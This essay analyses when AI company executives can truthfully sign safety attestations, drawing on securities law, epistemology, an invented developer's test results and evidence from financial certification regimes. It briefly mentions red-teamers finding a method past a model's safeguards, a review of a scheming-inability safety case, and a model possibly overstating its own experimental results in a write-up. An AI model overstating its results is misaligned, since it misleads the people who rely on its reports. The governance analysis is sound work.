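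A reader takes an opinion like this to imply that the speaker has a suitable basis for it. The Court's example, which the law firm Seyfarth quotes, is a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know that lawyers can be wrong, but they expect a company to base such a statement on more than intuition, however sincere.

The rule has limits that protect careful speakers. Courts read an opinion together with its hedges, its disclaimers and the customs of the industry (Washington Legal Foundation, 2015). Investors must also challenge the basis for the opinion, not merely show that it was wrong (Robbins Geller, *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability*).

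If a chief executive states "We believe this model is safe to release" after reading a two-line message from the head of safety, the statement may mislead investors even if the executive believes it. It is less clear how much testing investors would expect, because AI developers have no customary procedure for forming such an opinion, as accountants do for an opinion on a company's accounts. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by saying what it did before forming the opinion.

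AI executives already sign documents that this rule covers. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, which the Securities Act requires the chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the board to sign. In it, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section fills 90 pages (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when that company went public (chart in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

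An executive can sign the statement that a technology "could" be catastrophic without understanding how it works. But a long, alarming warning can still give an unfair impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones and plays down the danger. Investors who wanted to sue over that would have to identify facts that Anthropic knew and left out, not just disagree about emphasis, and show that the omission made something in the filing misleading. If they could do that, a general warning about catastrophe would be a poor defense.

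### Who counts as an expert

Omnicare's investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which also has unusually precise rules on relying on experts. A company is liable for a materially false registration statement even if nobody was at fault. Directors and the executives who sign can defend themselves by showing they were diligent, but the standard depends on whether the false passage was made on an expert's authority.

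For most of the document, a signer must have investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that it was true. For a part made on an expert's authority, such as the audited accounts, a signer who is not that expert does not have to investigate, but must not have believed, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that it was untrue. Even so, in a 2004 ruling on WorldCom's bonds, a federal judge held that the banks selling them could not rely on audited accounts if there were warning signs that something was wrong.

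Experts include accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement. The filing must name the expert, who must consent in writing and then becomes liable for the expert's part of it. Helping with the document does not make someone an expert. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court rejected the argument that lawyers' drafting made the whole document an expert's work.

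A developer's own safety team might qualify as experts even though they are employees, since mining companies can name staff geologists as experts on how much ore they have. But an evaluator who consented to be named would become personally liable to investors, and AI evaluation has no license or settled body of standards that would clearly give a professional's statements authority. Unless the developer named its evaluators as experts with their consent, the chief executive would have to make a reasonable investigation of what they reported.

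An outside evaluator is a more natural candidate but might well refuse. When Congress exposed credit rating agencies to liability as experts in 2010, the largest ones refused to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. A small nonprofit evaluator would have even more to fear from a lawsuit by shareholders of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model that drafted the analysis could not be an expert in this sense, because it has no profession, cannot legally consent and cannot pay damages. Its analysis is therefore the company's own statement, and the signers have to investigate it.

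A model could run real experiments and still overstate the results in its write-up, and an executive who read only the write-up would be misled.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents do best on tasks where success is easy to verify. Some safety work, such as counting refusals, fits that description. Deciding whether a model failed a test because it lacked an ability or because the test method was poor is much more open-ended. In a newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who warn that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty, because people who use it later can't tell that it is wrong. A chief executive at the top of a chain of reports is as far from the experiment as anyone, so an employee should check the figures in a model-written analysis against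 the original logs and take responsibility for the conclusions.

### Second-hand knowledge

All of this assumes that signing on someone else's word is acceptable if that person is reliable enough. In *Assertion and Isolated Secondhand Knowledge* (2011), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey disputes this for experts. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist is away when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reviews them and has time to tell the specialist only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. She then tells the patient, "You have pancreatic cancer."

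Lackey accepts that the specialist knows the diagnosis, since it is true and came from a reliable source. But she argues that the specialist shouldn't assert it, because this knowledge is second-hand and isolated. The specialist knows almost nothing else about the case, so she cannot explain the diagnosis or say how advanced the cancer is. The patient is entitled to expect more from an expert than a conclusion repeated from someone else.

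Mona Simion replies, in *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough* (2016), that knowing something is enough to make asserting it proper as far as knowledge is concerned. If a situation seems to require more, the extra requirement comes from other norms. On this view, the specialist failed her patient as a doctor but did not break a general rule about what people may assert.

Executives could also object that they aren't experts and that no large company could publish an annual report if its leaders had to know everything first-hand. That is a fair answer to a ban on all second-hand knowledge, but Lackey objects to knowledge that is both second-hand and isolated. A chief executive who asks the head of safety for the reasons behind a conclusion, and for the results that count against it, still has second-hand knowledge but can explain it and answer some questions. Naming the source also helps. If the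 specialist had said, "My colleague has reviewed your scans and believes it is pancreatic cancer", the patient would have known whom to ask. The *Omnicare* ruling gives signers a legal reason to name their sources, because readers who know the basis for a statement are less likely to assume a better one.

### The questions to ask before signing

The executive should begin by reading the results as well as the summary, and comparing them with what other parts of the company have reported. The people who did the work can then answer the questions that the papers leave open:

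- What has changed since the tests, and who would know?
- Which tests ended early, never ran or gave results that the summary leaves out?
- What did we hold back from the outside evaluators?
- Did a model write any of this analysis, and who checked it against the logs?
- What about this model can none of us explain?
- Who disagrees with the conclusion, and when can I talk to them?

An executive who gets unsatisfactory answers has a further duty to follow up before signing, because signing after hearing that nobody has checked the change log is reckless, not just negligent. A dated note of the questions and answers would help an honest signer show what they believed at the time.

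The executive should put the last question to the evaluators directly, since a manager who has overruled an objection may not describe it well. The published statement can leave out some objections. In *Omnicare*, the Court said that a company would not mislead investors by omitting one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved. But the executive has to hear an objection to know whether it can be left out. If it comes from the only person who read the transcripts of the failed tests, six approvals from people who read the summary should not outweigh it.

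## Which statements about a model an executive can sign

An executive who has asked those questions still has to decide which sentences to sign, and that depends on the facts. Pellworth is an invented AI developer, and Pellworth 5 is its invented model. The company plans to release version 5.0.2 on Wednesday, March 10, 2027. The day before, its chief executive knows the following:

- Pellworth's safety framework lists 14 tests. Staff completed 13 of them on version 5.0.2. In the other, testers were spreading one dangerous project over ten days, but a server failed after six days and they stopped.
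- Testers sent the model 2,000 different dangerous biology requests with its filter on. It refused 1,988. Biologists judged that 3 of the other 12 answers would have been useful to an attacker. The framework allows useful answers to at most 0.5% of such requests.
- In a trial using a harmless stand-in for weapons work, 9 of 30 novices finished the task with the model's help. Of another 30 who had only the internet, 7 finished.
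- Six outside specialists spent 240 hours attacking the safeguards and found one method that reliably got past them.
- The company has built a monitor to catch people who keep trying, including those who use several accounts. Nobody has tested whether it works.
- Six of the seven safety reviewers support the release. The seventh, who read the transcripts of the successful attack, wants to wait two weeks while the team tests the monitor.
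- On April 21, six weeks after the release, Pellworth plans to replace this version with 5.1, which will be able to work unattended for eight hours.

### Four tests for a sentence

The chief executive can sign a sentence if it passes four tests:

1. Some fact that people can check would make it false.
2. Someone in the company has adequate evidence for it.
3. The signer has asked about that evidence and about dissent.
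4. It will stay true for the period it covers.

The first test rules out statements such as "We take safety extremely seriously", which no investigator could disprove. Ideally, people could disprove a false statement before anybody gets hurt, for example by checking an entry in a test log. A statement that only a catastrophe could disprove is of little use to someone deciding whether to use the model.

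A statement that claims more needs more evidence. Brundage and colleagues illustrate this with a sample conclusion for each of their assurance levels. After three weeks of testing a system from outside, an auditor could report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An auditor who had spent months with internal records could report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The first conclusion includes the length of the testing and the type of access, and an executive's statements should include their limits in the same way.

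The third test is about the signer's own effort. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people who decide on a deployment should each write a Personal Understanding Statement. For each part of the safety argument, they state whether they can reconstruct and defend it themselves or are relying on someone else and, if so, why that person deserves their trust. Pellworth's chief executive could probably explain why the biology test matters, but would have to rely on the biologists to judge which answers were useful.

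Barrett and colleagues also suggest ways to check such a statement, such as having the decision-maker defend the argument without help from an AI system or look for the flaw in a plausible machine-written analysis. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company and designed checks of this kind, but they have not yet tried the checks on anyone.

The signer has to ask about dissent separately because a well-edited report may leave it out. Barrett and colleagues' warning signs include a safety argument in which dissenting expert views have been "smoothed away". NASA's formal dissent process is meant to give decision-makers all the relevant facts and concerns in time, according to its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. At Pellworth, the chief executive should therefore talk to the seventh reviewer before Wednesday.

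The fourth test matters even for sentences about the past. "We ran these tests in February" will always be true, but customers will read it as a statement about the model they are using now. Brundage and colleagues would have each certificate specify the model version, the safety settings, how users reach the model, and which changes would require a new review. Since the field has not agreed on those changes, Pellworth would have to write its own list. The certificate should also say which versions it leaves out, such as any that only Pellworth's staff use.

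### Ten draft sentences

| Draft sentence | Verdict | Reason | Version the executive could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran the tests on the attached list on version 5.0.2." | Sign | The test logs would show if it were false. | As drafted, if the list says that one test ended early |
| "The model refused 1,988 of 2,000 dangerous biology requests." | Amend | It is true but leaves out the worst answers. | Add: "Three of its 12 answers would have been useful to an attacker." |
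| "We followed our framework except as listed." | Sign once someone has checked every step | Company records could contradict it. | "We completed every step in our framework except one test, which ended after six of ten days." |
| "I know of no undisclosed result that contradicts this report." | Sign after asking | An executive who never asked could say the same. | "I asked everyone who led a test about contrary results. I know of none that we left out." |
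| "Our safety team supports this release." | Amend | One reviewer opposes it. | "Six of seven safety reviewers support this release. We attach the seventh's reasons." |
| "The safeguards are reasonably designed." | Amend | It is an opinion, and it covers a monitor that nobody has tested. | "For the attached reasons, I believe the filter is reasonably designed to block dangerous biology requests. We have not tested the account monitor." |
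| "The model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons." | Refuse | The trial was too small to show this. | "In our trial, 9 of 30 novices finished the task with the model and 7 of 30 without it. We cannot tell from this whether it helps." |
| "Version 5.1 will be at least as safe." | Refuse | Nobody has tested version 5.1. | "We will not release version 5.1 until we have repeated these tests on it and published the results." |
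| "The risk is acceptable." | Amend | It presents a decision as a finding. | "I have decided that the company should accept the remaining risk. I attach my reasons." |
| "The model is safe." | Refuse | No test can establish it. | None |

The sentence about the framework is harder to sign if the framework contains judgments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers. In the version of Anthropic's policy that it quotes, safeguards are intended to reduce risk "to acceptable levels". OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that has reached its High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An executive who signs that the company followed such a policy is also vouching for those judgments, perhaps without noticing. The amended sentence avoids this by covering only steps that someone can confirm were completed. It doesn't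 excuse the unfinished test, and a developer that California's SB 53 requires to follow its own framework could be fined for what the sentence admits.

A true statement about the novice trial could mislead. The completion rate was about 7 percentage points higher with the model than without it. With only 30 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 points lower to 29 points higher. Pellworth could truthfully write that it "found no statistically significant difference", and many readers would conclude that the model doesn't help, even though the trial is also consistent with the model more than doubling the completion rate.

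The executive attaches reasons to the opinion about the filter because readers assume that an opinion has a suitable basis, as the court recognized in *Omnicare*.

An executive cannot sign any version of "the model is safe" because people disagree about what would make it false. It could mean that nobody will ever come to harm, which no developer has evidence for. It could also mean "safe enough", in which case the executive has judged the risk acceptable without saying so.

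### What each view would change

People who want executives to certify controls would keep the sentences about the tests and the framework. They would add that someone had compared the tested version with the one about to go live, and that a named person had the authority to stop the release. They would cut the executive's opinion of the filter unless the company had a standard for judging the filter, and they would report the untested monitor as a weakness in the controls.

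Supporters of vouching for the product would find the amended sentences too timid and would add a conclusion in the style of California's rule for automated vehicles: "Based on these tests, I am satisfied that the safeguards are good enough for release." The chief executive could sign that only after finding a convincing answer to the seventh reviewer. These supporters would probably tell Pellworth to finish its tests instead of listing the unfinished ones as exceptions.

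People who want companies to publish their evidence would keep every number in the table and ask for more detail, including the instructions the biologists used to grade answers. They would remove "reasonably designed" and any mention of acceptable risk, or at least insist on seeing the reasoning behind them.

If an outside verifier signed the statements about results and safeguards instead, the chief executive would attest that Pellworth had given the verifier everything it asked for, including the seventh reviewer's objection, and had made its promised corrections. None of the four views requires an executive to attest that the model is safe.

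### Who can call a risk acceptable

"The risk is acceptable" combines an estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm, and how bad that harm would be, with a choice about whether the benefits of release justify the risk. Pellworth's evaluators can help with the estimate, but no test result can settle the choice, and a biologist has no special authority to make it. The chief executive controls the launch date and the safety budget and answers to the board, so it makes sense for the chief executive to sign for that choice personally.

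US federal agencies already require an official to sign for risks of this kind. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, requires a senior official to decide whether the security and privacy risk of running an information system is acceptable. The requirement's stated purpose is accountability, and the official may not delegate the decision.

NASA requires more from the signer. Under *NPR 8000.4C*, a manager who accepts a safety risk must sign a form that sets out the technical case, the assumptions, the total risk and the criteria for accepting it. Specialists called technical authorities then sign statements on whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether they agree that it is acceptable. If a technical authority disagrees, the decision goes up a level. If Pellworth had this rule and the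 seventh reviewer were a technical authority, the board would have to decide on the release.

NASA also requires consent on behalf of the people who would bear the risk. An official spokesperson for the astronauts and the astronauts' chain of supervisors must formally consent. The NASA Administrator, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, consents for the general public. Nobody has given Pellworth's chief executive a similar mandate. The chief executive can accept the risk for the company, but "The risk is acceptable" sounds like a decision on behalf of everyone exposed to it. The amended sentence therefore describes what the chief executive has decided for Pellworth.

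Aviation executives are in a better position because they can sign a factual comparison with an external limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

AI companies mostly set their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That wording doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and basing release decisions on them, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. CSET, a research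 center at Georgetown University, adds that companies must define measurable criteria in advance. This at least prevents an executive from choosing the limit after seeing the results.

Pellworth is within its own limit. Three useful answers to 2,000 requests is a rate of 0.15%, and the framework allows 0.5%. The 3/n bound applies only when there are no useful answers, but the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 0.39% with 95% confidence.

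But the limit applies to the average request, and an attacker could reuse the method that the outside specialists found. Ziosi and colleagues find similar weaknesses at real companies, which set thresholds for what a model can do instead of measuring risk. The companies often leave no safety margin for test errors, and they tend to judge each risk separately without explaining how to combine them. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

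Sometimes a company accepts a risk without saying so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a safety case in which Google DeepMind called some objections to its argument important but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers had to assume the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. For safety-critical systems, they recommend checking that someone has assessed each remaining doubt, told others about it and accepted it.

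A statement about a decision can pass the first of the four tests even though it contains a value judgment. "I have decided that the company should accept the remaining risk" would be false if the head of product had made the decision, and the attached reasons would be false if they were not the real ones. The chief executive's emails might show that either is false. An attestation can be truthful even if the decision it records is poor. On these facts, Pellworth should probably wait, since two weeks is a short delay and the monitor may be its main defense against someone using the specialists' method, but an executive who released the model anyway could still sign a truthful statement.

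### Statements about the next version

A hospital that signs a one-year contract in March will use version 5.0.2 for only six weeks, so it will want to know about version 5.1 as well. Pellworth can tell it little, because the results for 5.0.2 do not carry over to a different model, and none of them show what a model might do during eight hours of unattended work.

The executive can replace the forecast with a promise about the company's conduct. "We will not release version 5.1 until we have repeated these tests" is truthful if the executive means it and the company has made it possible, for example by reserving the test team for the two weeks before April 21. If the team already has other work for those weeks, the executive should not sign. Pellworth could also set the pass mark now, as the FDA's change control plans do, so that nobody can lower it as the launch date approaches.

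The staff may have useful expectations about version 5.1, and the executive can report them as expectations: "Our evaluators expect version 5.1 to be better at planning laboratory work. They do not know whether the filter will work as well." A customer who is told this can prepare, for example by delaying the switch to the new version.

Version 5.0.2 could also become more dangerous without changing, if somebody published the specialists' attack method. The executive's signed statements about the tests would remain true, but the decision to accept the risk would have lost part of its basis. When NASA accepts a risk, its managers must record the assumptions behind the decision and how often they will review them. Pellworth's executive could likewise state that the decision assumes the method is not public, have someone check every week, and withdraw the attestation if the method becomes public.

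### Publishing what the company could not establish

If the company published only the sentences that survived this trimming, readers could fairly complain that it protects the executive and tells the public very little. Hearing that staff completed 13 of 14 tests would not help them much in judging whether Pellworth 5 is dangerous, and they would not know that the executive had wanted to say the model gives novices no meaningful help but had found the evidence too weak.

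The company should therefore publish what it could not establish along with what it could. Pellworth does not know whether its safeguards would stop someone who spreads a project over ten days, whether the monitor catches people who use several accounts, or whether the model helps novices. The first two gaps involve patient attackers, who are also the most likely to discover the specialists' method on their own. Readers can see from this list that Pellworth knows least about some of its most dangerous users, which none of the ten draft sentences would have revealed.

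Lawyers could make such a list useless by adding every danger they can imagine, as Andreessen Horowitz predicted they would under SB 1047. The method Barrett and colleagues propose includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand, which could keep the list short. Each entry records how well the decision-maker understands the matter and whether the decision depends on understanding it. Pellworth's chief executive doesn't know how the filter sorts requests internally, but the decision depends only on how well it performs, so this can go in an annex. The decision may also depend on whether the monitor works, and under this method the executive would have to find out, give good reasons for relying on someone else's judgment, or not go ahead.

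The executive should also say which part of the safety argument is weakest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers this, ideally after the reviewers have formed their own opinion. If Pellworth named the novice trial and an outside reviewer named the monitor, the disagreement would be worth investigating.

Disclosing gaps in testing could help attackers, who might open more accounts if they learned that a monitor was untested. Pellworth can tell the public that it has not verified its safeguards against persistent misuse, and give the details to regulators and outside verifiers. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit reports state what the auditors excluded and why, with a redacted version for the public.

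### A complete attestation

If Pellworth went ahead on Wednesday, its chief executive could sign this:

> I am the chief executive of Pellworth. This statement covers version 5.0.2 of our model, with the settings in Annex A, until April 21, 2027, or until we change the model or its settings. We completed every step in our safety framework except one test, which ended after six of ten days. Annex B gives all the results, including the three dangerous biology requests, out of 2,000, that the model answered usefully and the one method of attack that succeeded. I do not claim that the model is safe. We have not established whether our safeguards stop persistent attackers or whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. I questioned the people who led the tests, and I know of no undisclosed result that contradicts this statement. One of seven safety reviewers opposes this release, for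 the reasons in Annex C. I have decided that the company should accept the remaining risk, for the reasons in Annex D. We will repeat the tests before releasing another version.

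## Whether signatures and personal liability change conduct

Pellworth's chief executive could truthfully sign that statement, but the case for requiring it depends largely on whether signing would change how the company behaves. The executive might ask why a test ended early before signing, or the requirement might only add paperwork. This question matters to supporters of all four views, since outside verifiers can also sign without looking closely. Most of the evidence comes from finance, and little of it isolates the effect of a signature.

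### The first sworn certifications

In June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large US companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was August 14. If investors had doubted a company's accounts and the oath reassured them, its share price should have risen when the oath arrived. Researchers looked for abnormal returns, which are share price movements that the wider market does not explain.

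In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no significant abnormal returns among the 688 companies, whether they certified or missed the deadline. More than 95% had certified on time, and the rest were in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicized accounting problems. Haslem told Florida State University (2007), "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

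In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2003), the New York Fed economist Beverly Hirtle found a different result for banks. Hirtle studied 40 companies that own banks, all of which certified on time. On the day each one certified, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could have been chance. But those that certified at least five days early gained 0.8% to 1%, and the first two, on July 31, gained more than 2%. Most of the others also rose on July 31, perhaps because investors now expected them to certify too. Counting both July 31 and each company's certification day, the average gain was 0.85% to 1%.

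Hirtle argues that outsiders learn more from a bank's oath because they find its loans and fast-changing trading positions hard to judge. The gains were larger at banks with more of these assets. The total depends on counting July 31, when bank shares could have risen for some other reason. However, the 25 next-largest bank companies, which the order did not cover, had no significant gains on the same dates.

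Other researchers also disagree about the 2002 order. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found positive abnormal returns on average for certifying companies, while Griffin and Lont's *Taking the Oath* found none, although share prices became more volatile. Even a clear gain would show only that investors felt reassured, not that anyone had checked the accounts more carefully, and many of the accounts were already public when the SEC issued its order.

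### Financial reporting after Sarbanes-Oxley

Studies of company accounts come closer to measuring conduct. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, until 2002, US companies increasingly used accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, to improve their reported profits. After 2002 they did this less, but they relied more on business decisions that improved reported profits, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can truthfully certify accounts that include such a discount. Similarly, an AI developer whose executives had to certify test results might stop exaggerating them but choose easier tests instead.

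The signature may have had little to do with either change. Sarbanes-Oxley also tightened the rules for auditors and audit committees and lengthened prison terms for fraud. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had collapsed, and investors had become more suspicious. The certification rule applied to nearly every public company at once, so researchers had no good comparison group. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) found that overconfident chief executives took fewer risks and ran their companies better after the act. But the paper tested the effects of closer oversight and more diverse opinions, and the signature was only one part of the law.

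Peter Iliev made a better comparison in 2010, using a rule that initially exempted the smallest companies from section 404's review of controls. Companies just above the size limit, which had to undergo the review, reported earnings more cautiously than those just below it. Executives on both sides of the limit were already signing certificates under section 302, so the difference suggests that the review, though expensive, improved reporting beyond whatever the signatures had achieved.

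*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest companies may have been more willing to volunteer, in which case requiring the others to certify would not make them more honest.

Sub-certifications are even harder to study because companies keep them private. They usually become public after a failure, as at Knight Capital. Nobody outside a company sees the cases where a manager listed an exception and someone fixed the problem.

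### How often signers face punishment

Executives who sign carelessly have little to fear if nobody enforces the rules. In the United States, prosecutors have seldom charged executives with false certification, and they usually add the charge to a larger fraud case. HealthSouth's former finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to false certification and other crimes in 2003, and a jury acquitted its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005. The small number of cases is hard to interpret, because executives may be behaving well or prosecutors may be avoiding cases in which they would have to prove that an executive knew the certification was false.

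UK figures have the same problem. The bank regulator's review, the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), counted investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016. The cases the PRA had brought by then mostly involved breaches of older rules. Financial firms had about 7,850 senior manager posts, but in about four and a half years they notified the PRA only 16 times that they had disciplined senior managers for misconduct, a number the PRA called modest. Few managers may have deserved punishment, or firms may have handled some problems informally to avoid reporting them.

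### Experiments on signing and lying

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people lie less on a form if they sign a promise of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In two laboratory studies, a total of 161 participants reported their travel costs and their earnings from a puzzle task, and the researchers secretly knew how many puzzles each person had solved. The paper also reported that, in an experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, those who signed first admitted to driving about 10% more miles, which could have raised their premiums.

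Governments tried to apply the idea that people report more honestly when they sign a form before filling it in, but later studies did not support it. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six studies with 5,794 people. The team included all five original researchers, and one of the six studies repeated an original laboratory study with 1,235 participants instead of 101. Signing first did not reduce lying in any of the six.

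The team also published the insurance data, in which the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, none had driven more than 50,000, and apparently nobody had rounded a reading on the experiment's form. The bloggers could not tell from the data who was responsible. Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted* reports that the journal withdrew the paper. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later challenged one of the laboratory studies too.

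The failed replications mainly compared signing in one place on the page with signing in another, so they do not show that signatures are useless. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about signing compared with not signing. Experiments on honesty oaths address that question more directly. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online tax game for money. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The experts who helped select the oaths failed to predict which would work best, so a legislature should probably test the wording of an attestation before adopting it. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a smaller effect on average, and in one of its studies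 the oath increased dishonesty.

The participants who most resembled executives were students at a leading French business school. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, had 130 of them report the result of a die roll to another player. The researchers first invited about half to sign an oath to tell the truth, and all of those invited signed. The oath reduced lying by 70% when a lie would benefit the student at the other player's expense, but by only 14%, which could have been chance, when it would benefit both players. Lies that benefited both also paid the student more, about €3 instead of 30 cents, which may explain some of the difference.

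An AI executive may face something closer to the second situation, with far more money at stake. An executive who believes a release will help customers, employees and investors may not feel that an optimistic statement harms anyone. But these experiments all tested whether people would lie about facts they knew, not whether having to sign makes someone check the facts first.

### Personal responsibility in UK finance

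The UK's senior managers regime is a closer test of this. It gives each senior manager at a bank or insurer a written list of responsibilities and the duty, described earlier, to take reasonable steps. Firms must also certify every year that certain other employees are fit for their jobs. In the survey for the PRA's evaluation, 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that responded thought the regime had changed behavior for the better.

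Those percentages probably overstate the benefit. The PRA asked people it supervises whether its own rules worked, and it advised caution in interpreting their answers. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of the total. Employees' opinions may be better evidence. In a separate Banking Standards Board survey, the share of employees who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the group surveyed widened over that period, and banks were changing in other ways.

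The Australian study *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* examined how managers worked under a similar law, using a survey and 41 interviews with executives and the people who reported to them at 15 organizations. Executives felt more accountable, and this made them more diligent and proactive in managing risk. The researchers relied largely on what people said about themselves and their bosses, but the result is encouraging because it concerns the work executives did rather than their willingness to lie.

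The UK is now keeping senior managers' responsibilities while cutting much of the certification of staff below them. After a 2025 consultation, the government announced in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that it would remove the annual certification of these staff from the statute. The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden. Large firms complained of making thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A few warned that removing it could weaken accountability below senior management.

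In October 2026, UK regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority estimates the changes could save firms £229.9 million a year. The changes would also let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* consider this risky.

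The reforms are weak evidence that the certificates failed, because the government wants to promote growth and many of the 58 responses came from firms that would save money. The complaint is still plausible, because a manager who signs hundreds of similar certificates a year is unlikely to think hard about each one. An AI company that required a signature for every minor test could expect the same inattention.

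### Side effects

Personal liability may also make executives too cautious. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that UK Finance, a trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found that banks had become more careful about taking risks. That is welcome if they are turning down reckless loans, but less so if the loans are good. At an AI developer, extra caution could delay a dangerous model or a useful medical tool.

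There is little direct evidence on whether executives ask fewer questions or write less down. But the PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose required reference from a previous employer included an adverse comment, and that employees were sensitive about such comments. This gives a sympathetic manager a reason to leave a comment out. A safety reviewer might similarly soften a written objection if it could later be used as evidence against the chief executive.

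The evidence on recruitment is mixed. Most firms told the PRA that they could still hire the people they needed, but some had trouble attracting candidates from information technology and digital services, where the regime was less familiar and demand was high. The PRA had too little data to tell whether the regime was discouraging outsiders. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in 2009 that directors' pay rose after Sarbanes-Oxley and that premiums for liability insurance doubled. They studied boards and, like the other researchers, could not separate the effects of certification from those of the rest of the law.

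Insurance and company indemnities can also remove much of the financial risk of personal liability. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Executives are more exposed than outside directors, and insurance cannot protect them from prison. UK rules forbid financial firms to pay or insure the fines that regulators impose on their staff. The Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that its regime had led to more or larger cuts in executives' pay, although firms reported cutting bonuses over nearly 400 serious incidents from 2014 to 2018.

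### Applying the evidence to AI developers

Hirtle's results suggest that an attestation may be more informative when outsiders can see less, and they can see very little of an AI model. But investors had reason to believe the banks' signatures because auditors examined the accounts and Federal Reserve examiners spot-checked the information behind the banks' regulatory reports. An unaudited AI attestation would lack those checks.

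The UK regime also relied on more than liability. The PRA attributes most of the regime's success to firms and managers clearly understanding who is responsible for what. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, and in letters to firms they increasingly ask which manager will deal with a particular risk. Most frontier developers have no supervisor who regularly does this. Their chief executives are already publicly known, so naming responsible people would probably make more difference at lower levels, for example by settling who must check that a safety filter is still on.

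Clear responsibilities backed by regular checks probably make senior people more careful, but there is much less reason to expect a signature alone to do so. Comparing developers before and after a new law would not settle the question, because there are only a few of them and they would be changing in many other ways.

An experiment within those companies would be more informative. Six developers could let an independent team insert one realistic error into each of many safety briefings, such as omitting that a test had ended early. The team would keep a list of the errors and correct them before anybody acted on a briefing. For each briefing, a coin toss would decide whether the responsible executive had to sign a personal attestation. A second toss would decide whether the executive was told that an outside auditor would recheck the work. Researchers could then compare how often executives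 found the error, and see whether signing helped by itself or only when the executive expected an audit.

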